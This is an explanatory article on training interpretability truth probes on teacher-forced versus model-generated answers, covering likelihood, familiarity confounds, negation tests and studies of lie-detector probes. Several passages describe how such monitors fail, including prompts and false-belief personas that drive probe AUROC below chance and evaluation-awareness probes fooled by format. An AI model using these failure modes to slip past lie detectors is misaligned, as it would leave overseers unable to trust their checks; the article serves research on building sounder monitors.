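# Training Interpretability Probes on Teacher-Forced versus Model-Chosen Outputs

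## What a truth probe is and where its training answers come from

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state and predicts whether an answer is true. Researchers use these probes to catch false answers as a model writes them, and to find out whether a model has stored facts that it does not state, a problem that AI safety researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Every truth probe is trained on questions with answers labeled true or false. The model may have written those answers, or a researcher may have placed them after the questions. A researcher can also take a list of candidate answers and weight each by the probability the model assigns to it. The choice affects whether the probe detects truth or only something correlated with it.

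### Tokens, hidden states and likelihood

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write text, a program picks one token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Sampling can be adjusted with a temperature setting. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher values flatten them, so unlikely tokens come up more often.

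The model has a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B, a common test model). At each layer, it computes a vector of a few thousand numbers for each token, called the hidden state. These models use causal attention, so a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it.

The likelihood of an answer a to a question q is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(a|q) = P(a₁|q) × P(a₂|q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ|q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

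Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answering "What is the capital of Australia?" splits "Canberra" into the tokens "Can" and "berra". If it gives "Can" a probability of 0.6 and then "berra" 0.99, the likelihood of the answer is about 0.59. The likelihood of a full sentence naming Canberra is a product of more probabilities below one, so it can be much lower even though the sentence is just as true. Partly for this reason, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), a study of facts that models store but do not state, also computes a length-normalised likelihood, which is the nth root of the product for an answer of n tokens.

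### The linear probe

Most truth probes are linear. The probe takes one hidden state h and computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a single constant. The product w·h measures how far the hidden state lies along the direction w. The sigmoid turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, which is the probe's estimate of the probability that the answer is true. Some versions drop b. For instance, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) subtracts the average hidden state and then fits w alone, so the probe is a single direction through the origin.

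Training adjusts w and b and leaves the language model as it is. For an example with label y (1 for true, 0 for false) the logistic loss is

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

With p = 0.9, the loss is about 0.11 for a true answer and about 2.3 for a false one, so confident mistakes dominate the sum that training is meant to reduce. According to *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probe is kept this simple so that it reads what a state encodes and does not learn the task itself. A large classifier with enough examples might work out the answer on its own, and its success would then reveal little about the model.

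Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It is more informative than accuracy when one class is rare. For example, the probe in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States* predicts whether copying a hidden state from a written-out chain of reasoning into a direct answer will correct that answer. Only 17% of the states from Llama 3.1 8B correct the answer, so a probe that always predicted failure would be 83% accurate but have an AUROC of 0.5.

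Researchers normally compute a truth probe's AUROC over all the examples in a dataset, so most of the comparisons are between answers to different questions. Gekhman and colleagues warn that a scoring method can do well on these comparisons and much worse on answers to the same question. If a dataset had a hundred easy questions with right answers and a hundred obscure ones with wrong answers, a probe that recognised only which questions were easy would get a perfect AUROC, but it could not rank "Canberra" above "Sydney" as answers to the same question. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues therefore pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and calculate the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher.

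### Which layer and which token

A model with dozens of layers produces thousands of hidden states over a text of many tokens, so the researcher has to choose which ones to probe. Researchers commonly train a separate probe at each layer and keep the one that does best on held-out development data, as Gekhman and colleagues do. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) trains a probe for every combination of nine token positions and a sample of layers to predict whether a reasoning model will call an external tool.

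A probe on the last token of the prompt reads a hidden state computed before any answer exists. Because of causal attention, that state is the same whichever answer follows, so the probe must give "Canberra" and "Sydney" the same score. It can still predict the labels in a dataset very well. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer questions about a passage, trained probes on English or Hindi items, and tested them on Hinglish, a mix of the two languages. Probes on the last answer token reached AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99, and those on the last prompt token still reached 0.88 to 0.95. Singh took one greedy answer per question, so the question determined the answer and therefore the label.

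### Five sources of training answers

The Australian question can enter a training set in several ways.

The simplest way to get answers from the model itself is greedy decoding. If the question asks for the capital of Australia, the question-answer pair is labeled true when the model writes "Canberra" and false when it writes "Sydney". Each question contributes one example, and the researcher cannot choose its label.

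Sampling can give both right and wrong answers to the same question. A model that normally answers "Canberra" may sometimes write "Sydney" or "Melbourne" if it is asked the question 200 times at a high temperature. Gekhman and colleagues use this method to get wrong answers to questions that the model gets right by greedy decoding. They draw 200 responses at temperature 2, grade them and keep one of the incorrect ones.

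A model's own answers, whether greedy or sampled, must be graded before a probe can train on them, and a crude grader puts wrong labels into the training data. Gekhman and colleagues compared two graders on sampled answers. Exact matching against the reference answer accepted only 19 to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the type of question, because it rejected every paraphrase. A second language model used as a judge accepted almost all of the correct answers, and at least 90% of the answers it accepted were correct.

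When answers are forced, the researcher knows in advance whether each one is true. For a true example, the researcher places the dataset's reference answer, "Canberra", after the question, whatever the model would have answered. For a false example, the researcher makes up a wrong answer and puts it in the same place. This can be a mistake that people and models really make, such as "Sydney", or one that a model would hardly ever produce, such as "Nairobi".

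This procedure is called teacher forcing, a term from language model training. During training, the model predicts each next token of a real text, then receives the text's actual token as input regardless of what it predicted. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) describes this as training on real values rather than the model's own predictions. In probing, the researcher runs the model over a text fixed in advance, without changing the model.

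The last source uses free-standing statements, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" or "Sydney is the capital of Australia", instead of questions and answers. The model reads the statement, and the probe reads the final token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions* uses statements of this sort ("The city of Paris is in France."), both bare and inside prompts that ask whether the statement is true or false. The likelihood of a bare statement covers every word of the sentence.

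Many datasets mix sources. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from a model's training data to its outputs, pairs the correct answer to each question with a wrong answer the model generated or, if the model generated none, with a wrong answer from the remaining choices. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) separate "organic" errors, which a model made, from "synthetic" ones, which come from editing.

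### Identical text gives identical hidden states

For a fixed model and a fixed sequence of tokens, the model's internal state is the same whether it generated "Canberra" or was given "Canberra" in the place of its answer. During generation, the program picks a token and appends it to the input, where the model processes it like any other token. Nothing in the input indicates whether a random draw or a researcher chose it. With causal attention, no hidden state depends on later tokens, so one pass over the finished text yields the same state at each position as the model computed during generation.

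Researchers routinely rely on this. CH-Wang and colleagues note that the hidden states behind a response can be reconstructed from the prompt and the response by forced decoding. Esakkiraja and colleagues generate text with a fast serving program, then collect the hidden states in a full pass. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) calls its version a "generate-then-extract protocol", and Singh does the same with greedy answers. The phrase "teacher-forced pass" in a methods section is therefore not enough to identify where the answers came from, and very often it describes a model re-reading its own answers.

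The real difference between the two kinds of training lies in which question-answer pairs enter the data and in how they get their labels. Write h(q, a) for the hidden state after question q and answer a, y(q, a) for the label, and π(a|q) for the rule that supplies answers. Training then minimises

the average, over questions q and answers a from π(a|q), of loss(sigmoid(w·h(q, a) + b), y(q, a))

Switching from the model's own answers to forced ones changes π, the distribution of training answers, and sometimes how those answers are graded to produce y. The function h stays the same. Under greedy decoding, π puts all its weight on one answer per question. Under sampling at temperature 1, π equals the model's P(a|q). When each question comes with one reference answer and one fabricated answer, π gives each a weight of one half, even if the model would produce neither.

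The equality holds only if the tokens are the same, and in practice a forced pass can differ from the original tokens in several ways. Chat models use special tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends. A forced answer without them is a different sequence, so Gekhman and colleagues make every special token match what the model would have seen had it generated the answer. Leaving out the chat format can change the model's behavior as well as its hidden states. In Singh's pilot runs with plain concatenated text, all three models stopped answering and continued the prompt as if it were a document.

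*Broken Tokens?* (2025) points out that many token sequences decode to the same text, but the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, always produces the same one. A model can generate the others, and *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) explains why this becomes more likely as outputs get longer. Tokenizing saved text can therefore give different tokens from those the model generated. Saving the generated tokens along with the text avoids this problem.

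Differences in answer format are a more mundane problem and probably a more damaging one. If the reference answers are bare names and the model's own answers are full sentences, the last token of a reference answer is part of a name, while the last token of a model answer is a full stop. If a training set takes its true answers from one source and its false answers from the other, the probe could separate them by format alone.

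Decoding settings such as temperature affect which sequence a model generates, but not the hidden states of a given sequence, because temperature acts on the probabilities after the last layer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that even greedy decoding can give different outputs on different machines, because small rounding errors sometimes reverse the order of the two most probable tokens. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how this affects probes, using sentiment and spam probes rather than truth probes. Between runs that had produced the same tokens, 0.12 to 0.15% of the probe's classifications during generation differed, compared with 12.9% once the tokens had diverged. Rounding therefore makes hidden states differ slightly even when the tokens are the same, but the larger risk is that regenerating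 an answer produces a different one.

### Truth, likelihood, confidence and familiarity

A probe that separates the true from the false examples in its training set detects some property that differs between them, and that property could be any of at least four things.

Whether an answer is true depends on the facts, so "Canberra" is true whatever any model computes. Likelihood, P(a|q), is the probability the model gives to one particular string of tokens after the question. Confidence is how strongly the model favours one answer over the others, and it can be high even when no single string is very likely. For example, a model that gives "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" a probability of 0.45 each is confident that the answer is Canberra. Familiarity is whether the model has learned about the subject of the question, and it doesn't depend on which answer is given.

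Researchers cannot observe familiarity directly, so they usually approximate it by whether a question is known, meaning that the model has stored the correct answer. Gekhman and colleagues count a question as known if the model answers it correctly under greedy decoding. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes another method, which samples several answers and requires enough of them to be correct. With either method, a lucky guess can be counted as knowledge. The question about Australia's capital is a doubtful test because the world has only about 200 capitals, and Gekhman and colleagues exclude capital cities from their study as too easy to guess.

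For most well-known facts, the four properties occur together. The model has seen the subject often in training, and the true answer is both the likely one and the one the model favours. There is also reason to doubt that a model's hidden states always encode truth. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) argues that late hidden states must encode whether the model will refuse, because the model makes that decision, but need not encode whether its output is correct, because that also depends on the world. In its tests, probes on hidden states predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than the best baseline that used only features of the prompt, a margin within the noise.

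Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give an example of how a false answer can rest on familiar associations. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is wrong (he was born in Honolulu), but Obama is a familiar subject and his link to Chicago is strong in the training data. The same model may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" because it has learned nothing about her and the sentence requires a city. A truth detector should reject both answers, while a familiarity detector would accept the first.

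To test existing detectors, Cheang and colleagues collected LLaMA-3-8B's greedy answers to 12,293 such prompts. They blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its output probabilities shifted. They classified a wrong answer as resting on learned associations if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers. The detection methods they tested had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.69 on those errors and 0.86 to 0.93 on the other errors, which made up 7,381 of the 8,787 wrong answers. If a probe is trained on this model's greedy answers without filtering them, most of the errors in its training data will be ones that a familiarity detector could also catch.

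## How the choice of answers changes what the label tracks

The familiar-subject errors that Cheang and colleagues found are part of a wider problem, which Gekhman and colleagues describe in an appendix on training a truth probe. They distinguish four cases, according to whether the model knows the answer to the question and whether the written answer is correct.

| | The model knows the answer | The model does not know the answer |
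|---|---|---|
| The answer given is correct | A: known and correct | C: unknown and correct |
| The answer given is wrong | B: known and wrong | D: unknown and wrong |

If a model has stored Australia's capital, "Canberra" falls in cell A and "Sydney" in cell B. If the model has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston, any birthplace it gives for her falls in cell C if correct by chance and in cell D if wrong.

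A truth probe is supposed to separate correct answers (top row) from incorrect ones (bottom row). It can use stored knowledge to do this only for known questions (left column), because for an unknown question the model has stored nothing that links the correct answer to the subject. A probe that separates C from D must be using some other difference between the answers. For this reason, Gekhman and colleagues train mostly on known questions.

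### Own answers follow knowledge, fabricated answers follow likelihood

Models tend to answer correctly only when they know the answer, so their own answers fall mostly in A and D, where every true answer belongs to a known question and every false answer to an unknown one. A probe could therefore fit the labels by detecting whether a question is known, perhaps from how familiar its subject is, without using the truth of the answer.

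How evenly answers fall across the cells depends on how researchers measure knowledge. If they call a question known whenever the greedy answer is correct, a model's greedy answers can only fall in A and D, and the label is identical to whether the question is known. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, used a separate test. They asked each of three models (7 to 9 billion parameters) every question six times, after a few worked examples, and counted a question as known if all six responses contained the correct answer. They then asked again with different prompts. When the new prompt simply requested factual answers or was written in the voice of an invented persona, the models got 4 to 6% of the known questions wrong on the TriviaQA question set and 8 to 13% on Natural Questions. The error rate was 11 to 24% when the prompt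 began with three wrongly answered questions. Cell B is therefore small but not empty, and it is larger when the prompt contains wrong answers.

A truth probe trained on a model's own answers can come close to being a detector of questions the model knows. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) trained a model to predict whether it could answer a question, using 30 answers per question sampled at temperature 1. If 20 were correct, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". A truth probe built from the same 30 answers would use the same labels but include each answer with the question. If the probe ignored the answers, it would be learning the paper's task of predicting whether the model knows.

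If each question is paired with one correct and one wrong forced answer, known and unknown questions each have as many true examples as false ones, so familiarity cannot predict the label. However, researchers often fabricate the wrong answers, and models usually assign these low probability, while the reference answer to a known question usually has high probability. Gekhman and colleagues warn that a probe trained on such pairs may learn to detect likelihood instead of correctness.

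### A worked example with 100 questions

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. It answers 95% of the known questions correctly, in line with the TriviaQA error rates above, and guesses right on 10% of the unknown ones. One researcher trains a probe on the model's 100 greedy answers. Another teacher-forces two answers to each of the same questions, the reference answer and a fabricated one.

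| | Own answers | Forced answers |
|---|---|---|
| A: known and correct | 57 | 60 |
| B: known and wrong | 3 | 60 |
| C: unknown and correct | 4 | 40 |
| D: unknown and wrong | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 200 |

A rule could call an answer true whenever the question is known. On the model's own answers, this rule is right in cells A and D, or 93% of the time. Its AUROC is also about 0.93, and many papers would report it as a good truth probe. On the forced answers, the same rule is right 100 times out of 200, no better than guessing.

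For the forced answers, a better rule is to call the more likely of the two answers true. If this rule always works on known questions and works half the time on unknown ones, it gets all 120 known pairs right and, on average, 40 of the 80 unknown pairs, for an accuracy of 80%. A probe gets only one answer at a time, so it would have to approximate this rule with a cutoff on likelihood and would probably do somewhat worse.

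A probe that read the model's stored answers could call an answer true only if it matched the stored one. On the model's own answers, this rule is right in A, B and D, or 96% of the time, which is only three points better than recognising known questions. On the forced answers, it is right on all 120 pairs from known questions, where it gives the same verdicts as the likelihood rule. It rejects both answers to every unknown question, so it is right on 40 of the other 80 pairs. Its overall accuracy on the forced answers is therefore 80%, the same as the likelihood rule's.

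On the model's own answers, a probe that outputs 0.61 for everything, the overall share of true answers, has an average logistic loss of 0.67. The loss falls to 0.25 if the probe reads only whether the question is known, and to 0.13 if it reads whether the answer matches the stored one. So a probe can still lower its loss by learning about the answers, because one that only recognises known questions is confidently wrong on the three examples in B. But only seven examples count against that shortcut, and four of them, those in C, are lucky guesses that stored knowledge can't explain either. The remaining three are very little to fit a direction on when hidden states have several thousand numbers.

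Assuming coin-toss accuracy on unknown questions may make the forced design look better than it is. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) criticises an earlier dataset for false statements such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A model can assign a low probability to such a statement without having stored the correct fact. If all the fabricated answers were this implausible, the likelihood rule would also work on unknown questions, and its accuracy could approach 100%. Likelihood would then predict the labels better than the model's knowledge does.

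### Two features are separable only where they disagree

Both problems arise because the training loss depends only on the probe's outputs and the labels, so using any readable feature that predicts the label lowers the loss. If truth and likelihood agree on every training example, the probe can learn to separate them only from new examples where they disagree. When there are few such examples, which feature the probe learns may depend on which is easier to read from the hidden states with a single direction.

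The same thing happens with probes for properties other than truth. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studied probes meant to tell test prompts from ordinary use. In the standard training data, the test prompts had a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, and the ordinary prompts did not. A probe trained on this data classified 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests when they were rewritten in a benchmark format. Training on pairs that separated format from purpose reduced that rate to 7.2%.

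In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested truth probes on cases where truth conflicts with a rival feature. To set truth against likelihood, they gave the model a scoring rule that rewarded false answers and several questions already answered falsely, which made the false answer to the next question more likely than the true one. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on the contrast between instructions to be honest and to be dishonest had an AUROC of 0.40, so it ranked false answers above true ones more often than not. Two probes trained on simple true and false statements scored 0.98 and 1.00.

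That result is evidence against the claim that forced answers always produce a likelihood detector. Both statement probes may have passed because their training data included negated statements. "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false, so the familiar pairing of Paris with France appears under both labels.

The statement probes did much worse when von Klinski and colleagues tested them on correct answers that disobeyed the user and wrong answers that obeyed. The user asked for the answer to a sum in square brackets, but the correct answer came in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets. The two probes had AUROCs of 0.07 and 0.11, meaning they nearly always ranked wrong answers above correct ones. The researchers then trained a new probe on similar statements plus questions for which the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. On these added questions,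 the model assigned the wrong answer more than 99% of the probability shared between the two candidates, so the correct answer was neither the likely one nor the obedient one. The new probe scored 1.00 on both tests.

A probe can pass such tests and still track a feature that nobody tested for. Von Klinski and colleagues ran three tests for rival features on a probe that reads Gemma 4 31B's reply to "Did you lie?", and its AUROC was nearly perfect on all three. But it was 0.17 when they put true and false answers after a prompt that assigned the model a persona with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther.

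Testing only on questions where models disagree can also reveal a signal that an ordinary test hides. *Masked by Consensus* describes classifiers that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, using either that model's hidden states for the question or another model's. On the full test, the model's own states gave no better predictions than the other model's. The researchers suspected this was because the models mostly get the same questions right. When they tested only on questions where the models disagreed, the model's own states were consistently more informative for factual questions, but not for mathematics.

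### Greedy decoding leaves no comparison within a question

With greedy answers, the question alone determines the label, which is why Singh's probes could do well before the model had written anything. No two examples share a question, so the probe can fit the training data without learning to score "Canberra" above "Sydney" as the capital of Australia.

Sampling several answers at temperature 1 restores some of these comparisons, but it does not by itself change the balance of the cells. If the model in the worked example gave ten sampled answers per question with the same success rates, recognising known questions would still predict 93% of the labels. To remove this advantage, the researcher has to choose equal numbers of right and wrong answers to each question.

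An AUROC over the whole dataset does not measure how well a probe ranks answers to the same question. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore measured ranking across questions and within them separately. They tested five reasoning models on mathematics and science questions, using four measures of certainty based on output probabilities. For every model and measure, certainty was better at ranking questions by how often the model got them right than at ranking right answers above wrong ones to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, ranking within a question was close to chance on all four measures. These measures are not probes, but a probe trained on a model's own answers could pick up similar confidence signals.

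A probe can still partly distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained a probe on a small model's sampled answers to logic puzzles, using only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluding answers that had already stated a conclusion. Across 1,164 questions, the model's token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the probe did, so question difficulty could plausibly explain the probe's success. But in 73 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time, which difficulty can't explain. A separate language model that read the same text did about as well, so the text alone carried much of the signal.

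### What a test of the two risks would have to vary

Gekhman and colleagues use the argument from the four cells to justify their training method, but write that they "did not empirically validate whether these risks manifest in our specific setup". Their conclusion about hidden knowledge doesn't depend on this argument, since they needed only one probe that ranked answers better than the model's outputs did.

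Servedio and colleagues' experiments are relevant to both risks but don't settle either. They used a classifier with three hidden layers instead of a linear probe, and always tested it on topics absent from its training data. To control for likelihood, they chose false statements whose perplexity was at most 10% above that of the true version. Perplexity is the inverse of the length-normalised likelihood, so likely text has low perplexity. They also dropped facts whose true version was unlikely under the model compared with the alternatives. In Llama 2-7B, a classifier trained on the older statements, whose false values were drawn at random, averaged 83% accuracy on statements of that kind and 74% on the matched ones. Likelihood may explain some of the original accuracy, but a classifier that detected only likelihood would have scored close to chance on the matched statements.

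To study a model's own answers, Servedio and colleagues asked each trivia question ten times and kept only questions that the model got right about half the time. Each question therefore appears with both labels, so a probe can't predict the label from the question's familiarity. Average accuracy fell to about 56 to 59%. One would expect this drop if probes on own answers mostly recognise known questions, but also if the model had only a weak grasp of these particular facts, which would leave little for any probe to detect.

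A direct test would train probes on the same questions, model, layer and answer format, and change only the source of the answers. It would also need a measure of knowledge that doesn't depend on the training answers, such as repeated sampling, though this is imperfect. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) sorts errors by whether any of five samples is correct, but cautions that this shows only whether that decoding method can reach a correct answer, not whether the model knows the fact. Simhi and colleagues reduce the ambiguity by comparing questions where all six responses are correct with questions where none are, but this leaves out questions with a mix of correct and incorrect responses.

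The researcher could then compare the probe's average scores in different cells. A and B both contain known questions, so a gap between them can't come from recognising known questions. B and D both contain wrong answers, so if B scores much higher than D, the probe is responding to knowledge of the question. To separate truth from likelihood, the researcher needs known questions for which a wrong answer is more likely than the correct one. Simhi and colleagues' misleading prompts produce such cases, since the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt but prefers a wrong answer under the misleading one.

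Varying the mix of examples gradually would be more informative than comparing two finished datasets. If probes trained on the model's own answers recognise known questions because B examples are scarce, then replacing some A and D examples with B examples should shrink the gap between B and D. For forced answers, the researcher could keep the reference answers and replace the fabricated ones with increasingly likely mistakes. A probe that depended on likelihood should then get worse at ranking the old fabricated answers by how unlikely they are, and better at rejecting wrong answers that the model is likely to give.

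## Probes trained on forced candidate answers

In 2023, several research groups gave language models such as OPT and LLaMA true and false statements, or questions with right and wrong answers attached. They found that a small classifier could often tell true from false using the model's hidden states. Those models are far weaker than current ones, and later researchers have narrowed many of the original claims. But researchers still use the same kinds of dataset and fit directions in the same ways, and they still disagree about whether a probe trained on forced text detects truth or only how likely the text is.

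### True statements with one fact swapped

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built a dataset of 6,084 statements on six topics. For five topics, they used tables of facts, such as a list of chemical elements. They wrote a true statement from one row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made it false by substituting a value from another row chosen at random ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). For the sixth topic, general science, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each. Two people checked the results, and the researchers removed 48 statements that either person questioned.

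The researchers had the model read each statement and recorded the hidden state at the end of the statement. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it could learn more complicated rules than a linear probe. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b, compared with 50% for guessing. Prompting OPT-6.7b to judge the statements itself, with a few labeled examples, gave 54%.

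Azaria and Mitchell had a reason to expect this. A text that has just stated "The sun orbits the Earth" is more likely to go on to mention an old misconception than one that has stated the reverse, so a model can predict the next words better if it registers whether the last statement was true, even when someone else wrote the text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) later reproduced the effect in a one-layer toy model trained on text in which true statements appear alongside other true ones and false alongside false. The model first memorised individual facts, and much later its hidden states came to separate true statements from false ones along a line, which improved its predictions.

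Azaria and Mitchell also argued that their classifier was not detecting likelihood, because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length and on how rare its words are. OPT-6.7b gives "The Earth is flat" a higher probability (about 5 × 10⁻⁷) than "The world is round and rotates" (about 3 × 10⁻¹¹), but the classifier scores them 0.03 and 0.62, so it can't be detecting the probability of the whole sentence.

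A weaker version of the objection still applies, because a classifier could detect how surprising the swapped words were without tracking the probability of the whole sentence. In most of the training data, a true statement and its false counterpart differ only in the swapped value, and likelihood is a much better guide to truth within such a pair. OPT-6.7b assigns "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" about 60 times the probability of the same sentence with "baseball". Servedio and colleagues found lower accuracy with more plausible false statements, which fits this explanation.

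### TruthfulQA answers and the difference of means

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used questions instead of statements. They took the questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around falsehoods people often repeat, which supplies example answers labeled true or false. According to a reader's summary of the paper, they attached each answer to its question, ran the model over the pair and recorded its internal activity at the last token. They then trained a separate linear probe on each of the attention heads, the components in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

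The announcement of *Inference-Time Intervention* reports that probes on the best attention heads were over 83% accurate, while the model's own answers were right only 30% of the time. The 53-point gap does not measure how much truthful information the model encodes but leaves out of its answers, because the two tasks differ. The probe classifies an answer it is given, and a guess would often be right, whereas the model has to generate a truthful answer.

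Li and colleagues also used the labeled answers to change what the model wrote. During generation, they shifted the activity of the selected heads in the direction from the average on false answers to the average on true ones. This made LLaMA models considerably more truthful on the benchmark.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, turned the same difference into a probe. If μ⁺ is the average hidden state over true statements and μ⁻ the average over false ones, then

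θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ and p = sigmoid(θ·h)

after subtracting the overall average from each hidden state h. The method needs no training beyond computing two averages, but it can give a very different direction from logistic regression. Suppose hidden states have just two numbers, true statements average (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), and some irrelevant feature, such as the topic, moves both kinds back and forth along the diagonal (1, 1). The difference of means is (2, 0), which is where truth lies. Logistic regression would tend towards (1, −1), because the topic has no effect on a score taken along that line. That gives better predictions on similar data, but the direction is no longer the one along which the model stores truth. When the test data resemble the training data, Marks and Tegmark apply a similar correction by scoring with θᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ describes how the hidden states vary within each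 class.

To find out which direction the model uses, the researchers had LLaMA-2 label statements TRUE or FALSE and added the probe's direction to the hidden states of false ones. A score of 0 meant no change, and a score of 1 meant that the model labeled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-of-means direction taken from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85. A logistic regression direction from the same data scored 0.33, although the two probes classified statements about equally well. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a probe has found the direction the model uses.

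### Probes that fail on the word "not"

Before Marks and Tegmark's paper appeared, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They trained it on LLaMA 30b, trying three layers and keeping the best of ten classifiers for each. It performed well on topics it hadn't seen, but failed when they negated some of the test statements, such as by changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which reverses the correct label.

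| Test statements | Trained on plain statements | Trained on plain and some negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Science facts, plain | 81–83% | |
| Science facts, negated | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies, plain | 72–77% | |
| Companies, negated | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The ranges cover the three layers. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%, and five of the six classifiers trained only on plain statements scored lower. For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the plain versions of the test statements to the training data, along with negated statements from the other topic. The training data then included the facts being tested and many examples of "not", but the classifiers still did little better than chance.

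Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original classifiers were probably detecting a feature that correlates with truth in plain statements but not elsewhere. Likelihood is an obvious candidate, since adding "not" to a familiar fact makes it false but keeps the familiar words. But the reversal was only partial. A classifier with 82% accuracy on plain science facts would have scored about 18% on the negated ones if its predictions had depended entirely on a feature that negation doesn't change. The actual scores, around 40%, suggest a mixture of features.

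They also doubt that more varied training data would solve the problem. A supervised probe can always learn a correlation that holds throughout its training data but fails elsewhere, and adding negations removes only one such correlation. They raise a similar objection to unsupervised truth probes, which use no labels.

### The reply from negated statements

Marks and Tegmark designed their datasets with this criticism in mind. They used short statements that follow a fixed pattern, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" or "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", and made a negated version of each set. Each country appears about as often in the false statements about cities as in the true ones. Otherwise a probe could have learned, for instance, that sentences ending in "China" are usually true.

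They then measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the statement. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly, and −1 means they move in exactly opposite directions.

| Statements | Correlation between truth and log-probability |
|---|---|
| Cities, plain | 0.85 |
| Cities, negated | −0.63 |
| Spanish translations, plain | 0.95 |
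| Spanish translations, negated | −0.89 |

The minus signs appear because the most likely completion of a negated statement is usually false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country. A probe that detected only likelihood would therefore classify most plain statements correctly and most negated ones incorrectly.

For comparison, Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on passages that made no factual claims and ended in either the most probable next token or the hundredth most probable. It did well on the plain translations but worse than chance on sets where likely statements tend to be false.

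That probe should be compared with one trained on statements about cities together with their negations. The correlation between truth and likelihood is 0.85 for the plain statements and −0.63 for the negated ones. If the two sets are equally large and their log-probabilities equally spread out, the correlation in the combined data is at most the average of these, about 0.11, so likelihood is almost useless for fitting the labels. Probes trained on the combined data generalised better than probes trained on the plain city statements alone. Most of the improvement was on the negated Spanish translations, where a likelihood detector should do worst, even though the training data contained no Spanish words.

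The result also fits von Klinski and colleagues' finding that probes trained on statements and their negations still ranked true answers above false ones when the prompt made the false answers more likely.

### What the negation test leaves open

The test rules out likelihood as the whole explanation for probes that work on both plain and negated statements, but not for probes trained only on plain statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models of intermediate size may encode both truth and "close association", meaning that two things, such as Beijing and China, belong together.

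The training data affect which feature a linear probe relies on. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 if the two things named belong together and −1 if they don't. A linear probe that uses both features gives the score αt + βs. In plain statements s always equals t, so the score is (α + β)t, and the labels don't determine how much of it comes from each feature. In negated statements s equals −t, so the score is (α − β)t, and the probe gets them right only if α is larger than β. Training on both kinds of statement pushes β towards zero.

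In LLaMA-2-13B, the directions that separate true from false in plain and negated city statements are opposite in early layers, perpendicular in middle layers and aligned in later layers. A probe trained on plain statements could therefore pass or fail a test on negated ones, depending on which layer it uses.

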